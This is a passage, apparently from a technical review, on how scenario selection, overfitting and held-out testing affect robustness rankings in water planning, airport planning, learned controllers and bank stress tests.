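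McPhail and colleagues did not derive any of the 300 scenario sets from how the policies performed. Even the targeted sets needed only a judgement about which conditions are bad for the lake. The experiment compares three kinds of policy-independent selection, so it shows that rankings can hold when the spread of scenarios changes. It doesn't show that they would hold if the scenarios were drawn from one policy's failures, a change that reverses the order of A and B in the utility's example.

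The scores also matter when the ranking is stable. A regulator may approve a plan only if it passes in at least 80% of scenarios. The utility's reservoir just meets that standard over the whole square. It passes in only 55% of the pooled failures of A and B, so the regulator would refuse it even though it still ranks above the conservation programme.

### Four versions of the Colorado's future

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, published in 2020, is sometimes cited alongside the lake study as evidence about rankings, but its rankings are of water users, not policies. In the Upper Colorado River Basin, hundreds of farms, towns and companies hold rights to the river under the law of prior appropriation, which serves the oldest rights first when water is short. The researchers measured how vulnerable each user was to changes in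 the river's flow, using four sets of scenarios:

- an even sample centred on recent history
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the ancient climate
- an even sample wide enough to cover all the others

The users' robustness rankings differed from one set to another, as did the results of a sensitivity analysis of each user's shortages. Ciullo and colleagues call the changes in the sampled ranges, critical factors and robustness values dramatic.

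Which of two water users looks more secure could depend on the scenarios, even if neither user changes or influences the choice of scenarios. A farm might have a very old water right on a small stream that dries up in any bad year, while a town has a newer right that draws on a reservoir holding three years of water. The town is more secure if the scenarios contain only short droughts, but if they contain ten-year droughts, the reservoir runs dry and the town may do worse than the farm.

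This matters to an agency deciding which users to help first. It also matters for monitoring. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, water managers widely use sensitivity analyses to decide which changes to watch for so that they can adapt in time. An agency that relied on the wrong set of scenarios might watch the wrong factor. But the study gives no direct evidence about whether a different set would change the choice between two operating rules for the river. A rule that reduces everyone's shortages could rank first on all four sets even if the ranking of users changed from one set to another.

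### Narrow and wide futures

*Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compares two thirty-year plans for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. The Master Plan follows a fixed schedule, opening a new runway in 2020 and moving up to 70,000 flights a year to smaller airports. The adaptive plan prepares for these steps but takes them only when needed. For example, construction of the runway starts if traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and the runway opens five years later. The adaptive plan also limits the number of flights if the area affected by aircraft noise grows by 20%.

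The researchers used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 40 combinations of conditions, such as wind and the rate at which engines improve. They ran each plan 50 times in every combination, with a different random path of demand each time. On most measures the adaptive plan's results covered a narrower range than the Master Plan's. After thirty years, the area affected by noise ranged from 6.7 to 37.8 square kilometres under the adaptive plan and from 2.4 to 44.2 under the Master Plan. But the adaptive plan limits flights, and in its worst case it turned away about 948,000, compared with about 540,000 for the Master Plan.

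A later version of the experiment, published in 2012, varied the range of future demand. McPhail and colleagues report that the fixed plan outperformed the adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range, and that the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. They cite a similar finding by Phadnis (2019), who compared four ways for competing businesses to make decisions and found that the best one depended on how widely future conditions varied.

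A small calculation shows why. Suppose a fixed plan scores 95 if demand matches the forecast and loses 1 point for each percentage point by which demand misses it, in either direction. An adaptive plan scores only 88 at the forecast, because flexibility costs money, but loses just 0.3 points for each percentage point. The average scores depend on how far the analyst lets demand stray:

| Range of demand around the forecast | Fixed plan | Adaptive plan |
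|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 90 | 86.5 |
| ±20% | 85 | 85 |
| ±40% | 75 | 82 |

Every row uses an evenly spread set of scenarios that doesn't depend on the policy. Someone who trusts the forecast to within 10% should prefer the fixed plan, while someone who thinks it could be off by 40% should prefer the adaptive one. Calling one plan "more robust" without giving the range of forecast error leaves out the assumption that determines the ranking.

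Setting that range can involve choices that look purely technical. To simulate demand in the 2010 experiment, Kwakkel and colleagues fitted three probability distributions to yearly growth at the world's 30 largest airports. The Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme changes far more often than the other two, fit best by a small margin. They rejected it because it could make demand fall by more than 100% in a year, which is impossible, and used a lognormal distribution instead. That was sensible, but a Cauchy distribution that excluded the impossible values would have produced larger swings in demand, and probably a different gap between the plans.

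### Changing the shape as well as the range

Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, varied both the range of the uncertain factors and the shape of their distributions. They analysed designs for a reservoir in Ethiopia under four distributions: uniform, normal (bell-shaped), and a wider version of each. They judged each design by how much of farmers' water demand it met and by its economic value, using both regret and a threshold.

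Extending the distributions lowered the robustness scores, as expected, because the test then included harsher conditions. The choice of distribution also changed the results of scenario discovery for the most robust design, including which factors appeared critical and over what ranges. So even if an analyst chooses the same reservoir under every distribution, the dangers identified for it may differ, and so may the warning signs that operators watch for. Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling evenly over extended ranges. This makes an analyst less likely to miss a weakness near the edge of the plausible conditions, but the airport example shows that even sampling over extended ranges also favours policies that do well far from the forecast.

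Changing the shape of a factor's distribution can change how the policies rank, depending on the factor. Suppose the utility's analyst replaces the uniform distributions with bell-shaped ones centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Distribution | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and growth both even | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Drought and growth both bell-shaped | 2% | 9% | 5% |
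| Drought even, growth bell-shaped | 20% | 9% | 5% |

When both factors switch to bell-shaped distributions, every failure rate falls steeply but the order stays the same. When only growth switches, A drops from first place to last. An analyst could easily end up with the assumptions in that last row, since a utility may have good records of its customer growth and very little idea of how bad droughts will get.

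### Why the findings on rankings differ

The lake rankings mostly stayed the same, while the airport ranking reversed. Ciullo and colleagues found that reweighting scenarios for flood protection on Italy's Po River also changed the rankings. The experiments changed different things, so these results do not contradict one another.

McPhail and colleagues rearranged their scenarios within fixed ranges. The airport experiment changed the range, and the Colorado researchers changed both the range and the evidence behind it. Widening a range adds conditions that rearranging scenarios within the old range can't, so it has more power to change the ranking of policies.

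The policies differed as well. One airport plan suits a predictable future and the other an unpredictable one, so replacing predictable scenarios with unpredictable ones makes the second plan look better and the first look worse. Many of the lake policies differ mainly in how much pollution they allow, and harsher conditions make most of them perform worse at the same time. Whether the policies do badly under the same conditions probably matters more than whether they are for a lake or an airport.

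The choice of metric also affects which policy looks most robust. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, found that choosing policies for Lake Mead by preset performance requirements and a single type of metric led to severe shortages that this method had not revealed. Two studies that change their scenarios in the same way may therefore rank policies differently because one counts failures and the other measures the worst result or the size of the shortage.

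Before debating which scenarios to use, an analyst can check how much the ranking of shortlisted policies depends on that choice by taking each pair of policies and listing the scenarios in which each does better. If one policy does at least as well as the other in every sampled scenario, no subset or reweighting of the sample can put the other ahead on failures, average result or worst result. If each does better in some scenarios, some subsets will favour one and some the other, and the analyst can see which conditions a subset would have to emphasise to favour either policy.

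## Can the scenarios that shaped a policy also judge it?

The scenarios that shaped a policy usually can't also be used to judge it, because an optimiser adjusts the policy to suit those scenarios, and some of the adjustments don't help in any others. The comparisons so far have mostly been about how to choose scenarios for existing policies. But many policies in this field come from an optimiser that tries thousands of operating rules on a set of scenarios and keeps the ones that score best. Such a policy depends on its scenarios, even if they were chosen without using any policy's results.

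Suppose the water utility has 200 possible rules for running its reservoir, and each rule fails in 10% of plausible futures, though not in the same ones. The utility tests all 200 on 20 random scenarios. Each rule has a 12% chance of passing all 20 (0.9²⁰), so about 24 rules will do so. The utility picks one of these and reports that it never failed, but in new scenarios that rule will fail 10% of the time, like the other 199.

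In this example, the utility only picked a lucky rule. An optimiser can also shape a policy around details of the sample. If the worst drought in the set ends in July of the twelfth year, a release schedule that empties the reservoir that June will score well, but it would be disastrous if the drought lasted until August. Statisticians call this overfitting. It gets worse as the optimiser tries more rules and adjusts more settings, and a larger scenario set reduces it.

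### Training and test scenarios

Machine learning researchers deal with overfitting by dividing their data into a training set, used to fit a model, and a test set, used only to judge it. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies…?*, make the same division for water planning, treating policy design as training and robustness analysis as testing. Held-out scenarios are those not used in the design.

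They applied this to three large reservoirs in northern California, using 97 climate projections for 2070 to 2100. The optimiser could adjust 34 settings in the existing operating rules to improve flood control, stored water, water exports, river outflow and hydropower. They sorted the projections into three groups by streamflow, snowpack and baseline regret, their term for how much better the reservoirs could have done than under the current rules if the operators had known the future. They then split each group at random, which gave 50 training scenarios and 47 held-out ones in total.

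They trained policies on seven combinations of the training groups and compared them on the held-out scenarios:

| Held-out scenarios | Training sets that did best |
|---|---|
| 12 with high regret | The 13 with high regret, and all 50 |
| 16 wet, with low regret | The 30 that were wet or had high regret |
| 19 dry, with low regret | The 20 dry ones, and the 33 that were dry or had high regret |
| All 47 | No outright winner, but the 13 with high regret and the full 50 both beat every set without high-regret scenarios |

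Policies did best in futures like the ones they were trained on, and adding dry scenarios to the training set made them worse in wet futures. A planner who trained and tested on dry scenarios alone would have missed this.

Policies trained on the 13 high-regret scenarios did no worse across the full held-out set than policies trained on all 50. Training on the 13 took about 9,700 hours of computing, including calculating regret, compared with 24,500 hours for all 50. Choosing scenarios this way is baseline selection, because the current rules' results determine which ones count as high-regret. But the chosen scenarios were used to design the policies, which were then tested on other scenarios, so the selection could not distort the final scores in the way described earlier.

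The held-out scores still somewhat overstate how well the policies perform. Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues discarded every policy that failed to beat the current rules in all the test scenarios, so those scenarios were used both to choose the policies and to judge them. They applied the same filter to the policies from every training set, so the comparison between training sets is more reliable than the scores themselves. The two halves also weren't fully independent, because the 97 projections came from only 31 climate models, and the same model could appear in both.

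### What a clean record is worth

Held-out scenarios allow a claim about futures nobody has run. By the formula given earlier, a policy that fails in a share p of futures passes n independent random scenarios with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the analyst sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy does not fail in any of 300 held-out scenarios, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 1% of futures. The exact bound, p, is 0.99%. A quick approximation of p is 3/n, where n is the number of scenarios.

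| Held-out scenarios, no failures | Failure share below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a policy fails in more than 1% of futures, a test of this kind will wrongly clear it less than about one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, so the test is still useful.

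The same clean record on 300 scenarios used in the design does not support that claim. Suppose an optimiser tries 10,000 rules that each fail in 3% of futures, independently of one another. Each rule has about a 1 in 9,300 chance of passing all 300 scenarios, but there is about a two in three chance that at least one of the 10,000 will. If one does, the optimiser will find it, but that rule still fails in 3% of futures, three times the limit in the table.

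Held-out scenarios lose their value as a test if designers use them repeatedly. When engineers revise a failed policy and test it again on the same 300 scenarios, those scenarios become part of the design. Even choosing the best of several finished policies requires a statistical correction. To be 95% confident about every clean record among 50 policies tested on the same 300 scenarios, the analyst must raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 2.3%. Bringing it back to 1% takes about 690 scenarios.

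If a region has only 97 climate projections, holding back 47 for testing leaves only 50 for designing the policy, which may be worse as a result. This matters less when a computer can generate as many scenarios as the planner wants. When it can't, the result from California is encouraging, because policies trained on 13 well-chosen scenarios did about as well as those trained on 50.

### The distribution is an assumption

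"Less than 1% of futures" means less than 1% of the distribution the analyst sampled. Under deep uncertainty, that distribution is an assumption, and the analyst cannot check it by running more scenarios.

Suppose the utility draws 300 random scenarios with drought severity (d) distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, and its new plan fails only when d exceeds 0.999. The plan has about a 74% chance of passing all 300, and if it does, the utility can correctly claim that it fails in less than 1% of the sampled distribution. But a hydrologist who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a drought should also put the plan's chance of failure at 10%.

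The climate projections for California are a harder case because they are the ones modelling groups happened to produce, not random draws from a stated distribution. No failures in 47 random draws would put the failure share below about 6%, but the same result on 47 of these projections does not support any particular percentage.

An analyst can still put an upper limit on a policy's chance of failure if the parties agree on how wrong the sample distribution might be. The weight described earlier, c(s) = p(s) / h(s), is how likely someone thinks a scenario is, divided by how often the analyst sampled it. If no scenario has a weight above 5, the policy's chance of failure under that person's beliefs is at most five times its failure share in the sample distribution. A 1% limit on the failure share therefore guarantees only a 5% limit on the chance of failure. The condition doesn't hold for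 the hydrologist, who assigns a 10% chance to droughts that make up 0.1% of the sample distribution, which gives them an average weight of 100.

The parties could also each supply a distribution, and the analyst could draw 300 scenarios from each. A policy that failed in none of these scenarios would have an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate under each party's distribution, and under any weighted average of them. With three parties, the analyst could be at least 85% confident that all three limits hold.

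### A guarantee for a policy fitted to its own sample

For some problems, analysts can draw a valid conclusion from the design scenarios themselves. The method is called the scenario approach, and much of its theory comes from Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, two Italian control engineers. The planner draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest policy that meets its requirements in all of them. Let k be the number of decision variables, which are the quantities the planner can set. Let e be the largest acceptable violation share, meaning the share of new scenarios in which the policy misses a requirement, and let 1 − b be the confidence. If the problem is convex, this many scenarios are enough:

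N ≥ (2/e) × (ln(1/b) + k)

Suppose the utility has 10 decision variables and will accept violations in 5% of futures, with only a one in a million chance that the sample misleads it. Then ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, adding 10 gives 23.8, and multiplying by 2/0.05, or 40, gives 952.6. The utility needs 953 scenarios. (The formula is simplified to be easy to use, and the exact condition behind it needs only about 640.)

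Extra confidence requires few additional scenarios. Reducing the chance of being misled to one in a billion would take 1,229 scenarios. With the other settings at their original values, doubling the number of decision variables to 20 would take 1,353, and halving the violation share to 2.5% would take 1,906.

The same scenarios can both shape a policy and test it, as a case with one decision variable shows. Suppose the utility picks the smallest reservoir that copes with all 300 droughts in a random sample. The worst drought alone determines the size. Removing any of the other 299 would leave the design unchanged, so they work much like a held-out test that the reservoir has passed. The reservoir fails in a new drought only if that drought is worse than all 300. The chance that more than 1% of futures are that bad is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, the same figure as for passing 300 held-out scenarios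 without a failure.

In a convex problem with k decision variables, at most k scenarios determine the design, so the others can still test it. The k in the formula allows for the policy having been fitted to the scenarios. A policy fixed in advance would need only 270 random scenarios without a failure to support the utility's claim of a failure probability of at most 5%, with a one-in-a-million risk of error. Under the exact condition, judging a policy on the scenarios used to design it takes about 370 more scenarios than this held-out test, but a planner who uses a held-out test also needs separate scenarios for the design.

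Convexity is a demanding condition. It requires, roughly, that every blend of two policies that meet the requirements also meets them. This fails for a drone that can fly round either side of an obstacle, because a route halfway between the two would hit it. It also fails for many reservoir rules, which switch between modes of operation at set water levels. Without convexity, the number of scenarios that determine a design can be much larger than k. The California rules have 34 settings, so even if that problem were convex, the formula would require 1,913 random scenarios to keep violations below 5%.

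The guarantee also fails if the analyst builds the set by searching for failures, as in the loop that adds each policy's worst scenario. The proof assumes scenarios are drawn independently from one distribution, but a search picks each new one based on how the current policy performed. Suppose the utility starts with 50 random scenarios and a search adds 903 more, all of them severe droughts. Only 50 of the 953 scenarios are random. A plan that copes with drought but fails under fast demand growth in 6% of futures has about a 5% chance of passing those 50, far higher than one in a million. The search may well have improved the plan, but the utility needs a fresh random sample to estimate how often it fails.

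### Guarantees for learned policies

Control engineers have extended these ideas to policies that a computer learns by trial and improvement, for which k is often large and the problem is rarely convex. In one extension, they solve the problem first and then count the scenarios that determine the policy. The guarantee is stronger when there are fewer of them.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to controllers for systems such as a drone flying past obstacles in unknown wind. They drew 200 random versions of each system and trained one policy to maximize its lowest chance of success across them. The versions in which the policy's chance of success equalled this minimum determined the policy. The researchers used the number of these versions to calculate an upper limit on the risk, the probability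 that the policy's chance of success in a new version would fall below the minimum.

In three versions of the drone task, the limits on risk were 16%, 25% and 44%. Tests on new samples found risks of about 7% to 10%, so the limits held but were loose. In one of the other benchmarks, the limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The limits also depend on the assumption that the counted scenarios would produce the same policy if the others were removed.

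An earlier method computes a separate policy for each version of the system and guarantees only that a good policy exists for a new version. In the same experiment, Rickard and colleagues took the policy fitted to one sampled wind condition and flew it in another. It fell short of the guaranteed success level in 75% to 80% of tests.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) train a policy on some of the sampled environments and use the rest, the verification set, only to calculate the guarantee. The validity of the guarantee then doesn't depend on the training method, so designers can use a method that offers no guarantee of its own.

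Their method also works when nobody knows exactly how each sampled environment behaves. For example, a team might record some drone flights on each of several days without being able to measure the drone's true chance of success in each day's wind. Schnitzer and colleagues use the flights to calculate a cautious estimate of that chance for each day, then combine the uncertainty in these estimates with the uncertainty about which days the team happened to sample. A user can also ignore a few of the worst environments, which raises both the promised level of performance and the risk. With 300 environments whose results are known exactly, ignoring the worst one would raise the limit on the risk from 1% to about 1.6%, the same as for a single failure.

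### One scenario, several, or a whole set

Water planners often find candidate policies with many-objective robust decision making (MORDM). An optimiser searches for policies that do well in one reference scenario and returns a set with different trade-offs between objectives, from cheap policies that pollute more to expensive ones that pollute less. Analysts test these policies over many scenarios only after the search.

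This avoids using the test scenarios in the design, but it fits every candidate to a single future. Two other methods bring more scenarios into the search:

- Multi-scenario MORDM repeats the search in a few more scenarios, chosen because the policies from the reference scenario did badly in them. Each search still optimises for one scenario at a time.
- Many-objective robust optimisation scores each policy over a whole set of scenarios during the search, and optimises that robustness score directly.

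In an early version of multi-scenario MORDM, analysts used their judgement to pick the extra scenarios from the results of scenario discovery. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, proposed a repeatable procedure and tried it on the polluted-lake model from the previous section. They ran five random policies through the same 500 scenarios, which gave 2,500 results. They kept the 206 that were worse than the median on all four objectives: pollution, economic benefit, reliability and the steadiness of yearly releases. Then they checked every possible group of four, more than 70 million in all, and chose the group whose outcomes differed most.

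The selection was policy-independent, because the five random policies were not candidates, but it favoured conditions that were bad for those five.

The optimiser then searched for policies in each of the four scenarios and in the reference scenario. After the researchers removed policies with reliability of 80% or less, 13 remained from the reference scenario and 37 from the other four. They tested all 50 on 1,000 newly sampled scenarios. The 37 offered a wider choice of trade-offs, and many were more robust than the 13 on every objective except pollution.

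Searching in several scenarios helped in this experiment, but selecting them carefully may have made little difference. When Eker and Kwakkel repeated the search with four scenarios picked at random, they got 53 policies, compared with 37 from the carefully selected scenarios. In each group, one policy was in the better half on all four objectives by a metric that rewards good and steady results, and two were by largest regret. Those are slightly higher proportions of the 37 than of the 53, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be chance. Eker and Kwakkel also tried only one random set of four.

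### Comparing the three methods

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared all three methods on the same lake, with three types of policy. The first type fixes every year's pollution in advance, the second sets it by a rule that responds to the state of the lake every ten years, and the third applies such a rule every year. Multi-scenario MORDM used the reference scenario and four others, and robust optimisation used 50 scenarios spread evenly over the scenario space.

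The researchers then tested every policy on 10,000 scenarios and measured how often it met a threshold on each of four objectives. They pooled the policies from the three methods and removed any policy if another was at least as robust on every objective and more robust on at least one. The table shows how many policies each method found and how many of those remained.

| Type of policy | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | Robust optimisation |
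|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1 of 90 | 25 of 291 | 7 of 7 |
| Rule applied every ten years | 2 of 48 | 26 of 113 | 6 of 6 |
| Rule applied every year | 6 of 110 | 58 of 209 | 22 of 22 |

Almost none of the policies fitted to a single scenario survived, while every policy from robust optimisation did. But robust optimisation found few policies. Multi-scenario MORDM found many more, which is partly why it covered a slightly wider range of good trade-offs for all three types.

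If a policy passes in half of all futures, a score based on 50 random scenarios can be off by about 7 percentage points by chance, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000. An optimiser will favour policies whose scores are too high because of this error. Something like this may have happened with the rules applied every ten years, where multi-scenario MORDM produced more robust policies for pollution and reliability than robust optimisation did. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 scenarios probably pushed the optimiser towards policies that polluted more, which raised the economic benefit but led to more ruined lakes in the larger test.

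Greater robustness also came with worse performance in the reference scenario. The performance measure is higher when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. For fixed schedules, MORDM scored 0.283 in the reference scenario, multi-scenario MORDM 0.268 and robust optimisation only 0.053. The gap was much smaller for policies that respond to the lake, and in a few other scenarios robust optimisation came out ahead.

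Robust optimisation also takes far more computing. One search for fixed schedules needed 0.5 million scenario evaluations with MORDM, 2.5 million with multi-scenario MORDM and 15 million with robust optimisation. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend multi-scenario MORDM in most cases, and robust optimisation only when the policy is a fixed schedule and robustness clearly matters most.

That recommendation may depend on the lake, where all the policies found were vulnerable to essentially the same conditions. Scenarios chosen from the first policies' failures were therefore also hard for the later ones. The utility's reservoir and conservation programme fail under different conditions. If the utility searched for better plans only in severe droughts, because its first plan was a reservoir, it might find plans that fail when demand grows quickly. The 10,000 test scenarios would reveal that weakness,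 but only after the search was over. They also came from the same ranges as the 50, so the test doesn't show how plans perform outside those ranges.

### Fitting a policy to its score

An optimiser can exploit the robustness metric as well as the scenarios. In *Solving the robustness puzzle* (2024), Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues studied the optimisation method, the metric and the scenarios together for a proposed dam on the Upper Adelaide River in northern Australia (15 scenarios) and for Lake Como in Italy (nine). Each case had a set of similar scenarios for 2030 to 2039 and a more diverse set for 2080 to 2089. For each of six metrics, they either optimised robustness directly or optimised policies for each scenario separately and then chose the most robust policy.

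The two methods gave about equal robustness when the scenarios were similar, but direct optimisation was clearly better at keeping enough water behind the dam when they were diverse. At Lake Como, direct optimisation handled floods and low water levels better but supplied downstream users less well, so some of the gain came from favouring certain objectives over others.

One robustness metric measures how far a policy's worse outcomes fall below its median outcome, with smaller gaps rated as more robust. When the researchers optimised this metric for the Australian dam, the chosen policy scored close to perfect because its results hardly varied, even though it failed to meet demand on nearly every day in nearly every scenario. They avoided this problem when they used the metric to choose among policies that already performed well in at least one scenario. Huang and colleagues recommend optimising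 the average or worst result instead of metrics of this kind.

Testing a policy on held-out scenarios protects against overfitting to the original sample, but not against a badly chosen score. The robustness score here measured consistency, and this policy would have failed just as consistently in new scenarios. The researchers noticed the failure because they also looked at how much water the policy supplied.

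Huang and colleagues scored policies on the same scenarios that the optimiser had used. This favours direct optimisation, which adjusts policies to improve the score they later receive. Some of its advantage could be overfitting, because there were only nine or 15 scenarios and the operating rules were flexible enough to respond to many details. Testing the policies on other scenarios from the 2080s would help show how much.

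In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) point out that most robustness metrics respond strongly to the scenarios in which a system does badly, so a minority of unfavourable climate projections can largely determine the design. They optimised reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin separately for different groups of projections and found important differences between the resulting designs.

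Those differences matter most when planners disagree about which climate projections to believe. If one official distrusts the driest projections and another relies on them, a single optimised design hides their disagreement, because somebody has already chosen whether to include those projections. Repeating the optimisation without them shows both officials how much those projections change the design. This doesn't replace a held-out test, since each design is still fitted to its own scenarios.

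## How are stress scenarios for banks chosen?

Bank supervisors usually choose one severe recession and test every large bank on it. The policy under test is a bank's portfolio of loans and investments and its business plans, and the main result is how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Supervisors watch the CET1 ratio, which divides the most reliable kind of capital (common equity tier 1) by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

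The usual supervisory stress test starts from a scenario. A reverse stress test starts from a loss, and a worst-case search starts from a limit on how implausible the scenario may be. Given a scenario, its plausibility or the loss it causes, the method in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) works out the other two.

### One recession for every bank

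In 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 banks against a severe global recession. Investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk, and the prices of risky assets collapse. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the main variables with those of the year before:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment rate | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP, peak to trough | 7.8% | 4.6% |
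| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Low point of 3-month Treasury rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Low point of 10-year Treasury yield | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, income and remaining capital in this recession. Normally, a bank whose capital falls further must hold a larger buffer above its minimum requirement, so the test affects how much each bank can lend or pay out to shareholders.

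Giving every bank the same scenario treats them equally, which matters when the result has legal force. It also lets the supervisor add up the losses to see whether the banks as a group could keep lending. Adding up losses from 32 different scenarios would make little sense, because the scenarios would not all happen at once.

The recession used to test banks is policy-independent. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describe written guides for setting variables such as unemployment and house prices. These guides leave the Fed less room to tailor the recession to particular banks.

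One part of the test does depend on the bank's portfolio. A bank with substantial trading or custody operations must also estimate what it would lose if its largest counterparty, a firm on the other side of its trades, suddenly defaulted. The rule is the same for all these banks, but the firm assumed to default depends on each bank's business.

### What a common recession misses

Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, with the 10-year yield dropping by 1.8 percentage points. A bank whose long-term bonds lose about 8% of their value for each percentage point rise in yields would gain about 14% on them. The test cannot show what would happen to that bank if yields rose instead. Changing the scenario each year helps with this, but it also changes which banks face the harsher test. Based on property prices alone, the 2026 test was harsher than the 2025 test for a bank that lends mainly against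 offices, and slightly milder for a mortgage lender.

An Austrian example illustrates how large these differences can be. In *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008) modelled two portfolios, each with 100 loans of €10,000 to Austrian customers with a 2% chance of default. The loans were in euros in one portfolio and in Swiss francs in the other. Each portfolio had an expected profit of about €16,000.

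If the euro falls by 20% against the franc, customers with franc loans owe far more in euros, and many default. The franc portfolio then has an expected loss of about €53,000, while the expected profit on the euro portfolio rises slightly, to €16,150. If GDP shrinks by 3% instead, the franc portfolio still has an expected profit of €15,950, and the euro portfolio €14,249. A supervisor who tested both portfolios only against the recession would conclude that the franc loans were safer.

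### Starting from the loss

A reverse stress test can start from a bank's failure or from a smaller loss. Euro area banks have to provide one as part of their internal assessment of capital needs, known as the ICAAP. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise that replaced that year's ICAAP test for 110 banks. The ECB, which supervises these banks, also used the exercise to meet its own duty under Article 100 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive to stress-test banks at least once a year.

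The ECB told each bank to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. For example, if a bank with €15 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets lost €3 billion, its ratio would fall from 15% to 12%. A bank would not fail from such a loss, but the loss is heavy compared with the past 15 to 20 years, when EU banking sectors typically lost around 2.25 to 2.5 points in years when their capital fell. The banks had to trace how events would affect their loans, income and funding, and they could not assume any new government support.

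The banks submitted very different scenarios. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others included an escalation of the war in Ukraine or a trade dispute between China and the United States. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, and others combined recession with inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others, so the exercise covered both possibilities, which a single scenario cannot do.

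The results also exposed weaknesses in how banks test themselves. Some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to their most vulnerable loans. Several banks projected hardly any strain on their cash and funding alongside the large loss of capital, although past crises suggest that the two occur together.

The ECB could not rank banks by how much capital they lost, because it had told each one to find a scenario in which it would lose at least 3 points. It could compare how severe those scenarios were. But a bank that needs an extraordinary recession to lose that much may hold very safe assets, or its model may respond too weakly to bad news. The second possibility concerns the ECB because such a bank would underestimate new risks. Running every bank's portfolio through one common model would help show which explanation is right, though it would lose some of the detail in the banks' own models.

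Testing each bank separately also leaves out what the other banks do. When asked how they would respond, 59% of banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, 40% planned to sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% planned to issue shares or seek new capital. Each plan might work for one bank, but if dozens of banks try to sell similar loans in the same crisis, prices will fall and the sales will raise less than planned.

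A search can instead cover the whole banking system. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik look for plausible scenarios that push the system, or a single bank, towards its worst outcomes. The two searches can find different scenarios. If nine banks lend mainly against property and a tenth lends mainly to farmers, the worst scenario for the system will probably be a property crash, which the tenth bank might survive easily.

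### The worst scenario within a limit

Asking only for the worst scenario would lead to the absurd extremes described earlier, so banks need a limit on plausibility. In Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, the limit is a distance from the average scenario. Let r be the changes in the risk factors, such as share prices or exchange rates, and let μ be their mean. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The distance, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

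distance(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

With one factor, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlation, so when two factors usually rise together, the distance is smaller if both rise than if they move by the same amounts in opposite directions.

The search looks for the biggest loss among all scenarios within distance k. This usually takes an optimiser, but there is a formula for a linear portfolio, whose return is the weighted sum wᵀr, where w lists the share held in each factor. Its worst scenario is

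r* = μ − k Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

and its return there is wᵀμ − k√(wᵀΣw). The scenarios within distance k form an ellipse when there are two factors, and r* is the point on its edge where the portfolio loses most. Because w is in the formula, changing the portfolio changes the scenario.

Suppose two assets have a mean return of zero, no correlation, and volatilities of 20% and 10%, and k is 3. For an equal split, Σw is (0.02, 0.005) and √(wᵀΣw) is 0.112. Multiplying Σw by 3 and dividing by 0.112 gives falls of about 54% and 13%. The table tests three portfolios on one another's worst scenarios:

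| Scenario (first asset, second asset) | All in first asset | Equal split | All in second asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for all in first (−60%, 0) | −60% | −30% | 0 |
| Worst for equal split (−54%, −13%) | −54% | −34% | −13% |
| Worst for all in second (0, −30%) | 0 | −15% | −30% |

A supervisor who used only the top row would think that the second asset was free of risk, and one who used only the bottom row would think the same of the first. Each portfolio loses more in its own worst-case scenario than in either of the other two. These losses can be compared fairly because the same plausibility limit applies to all three.

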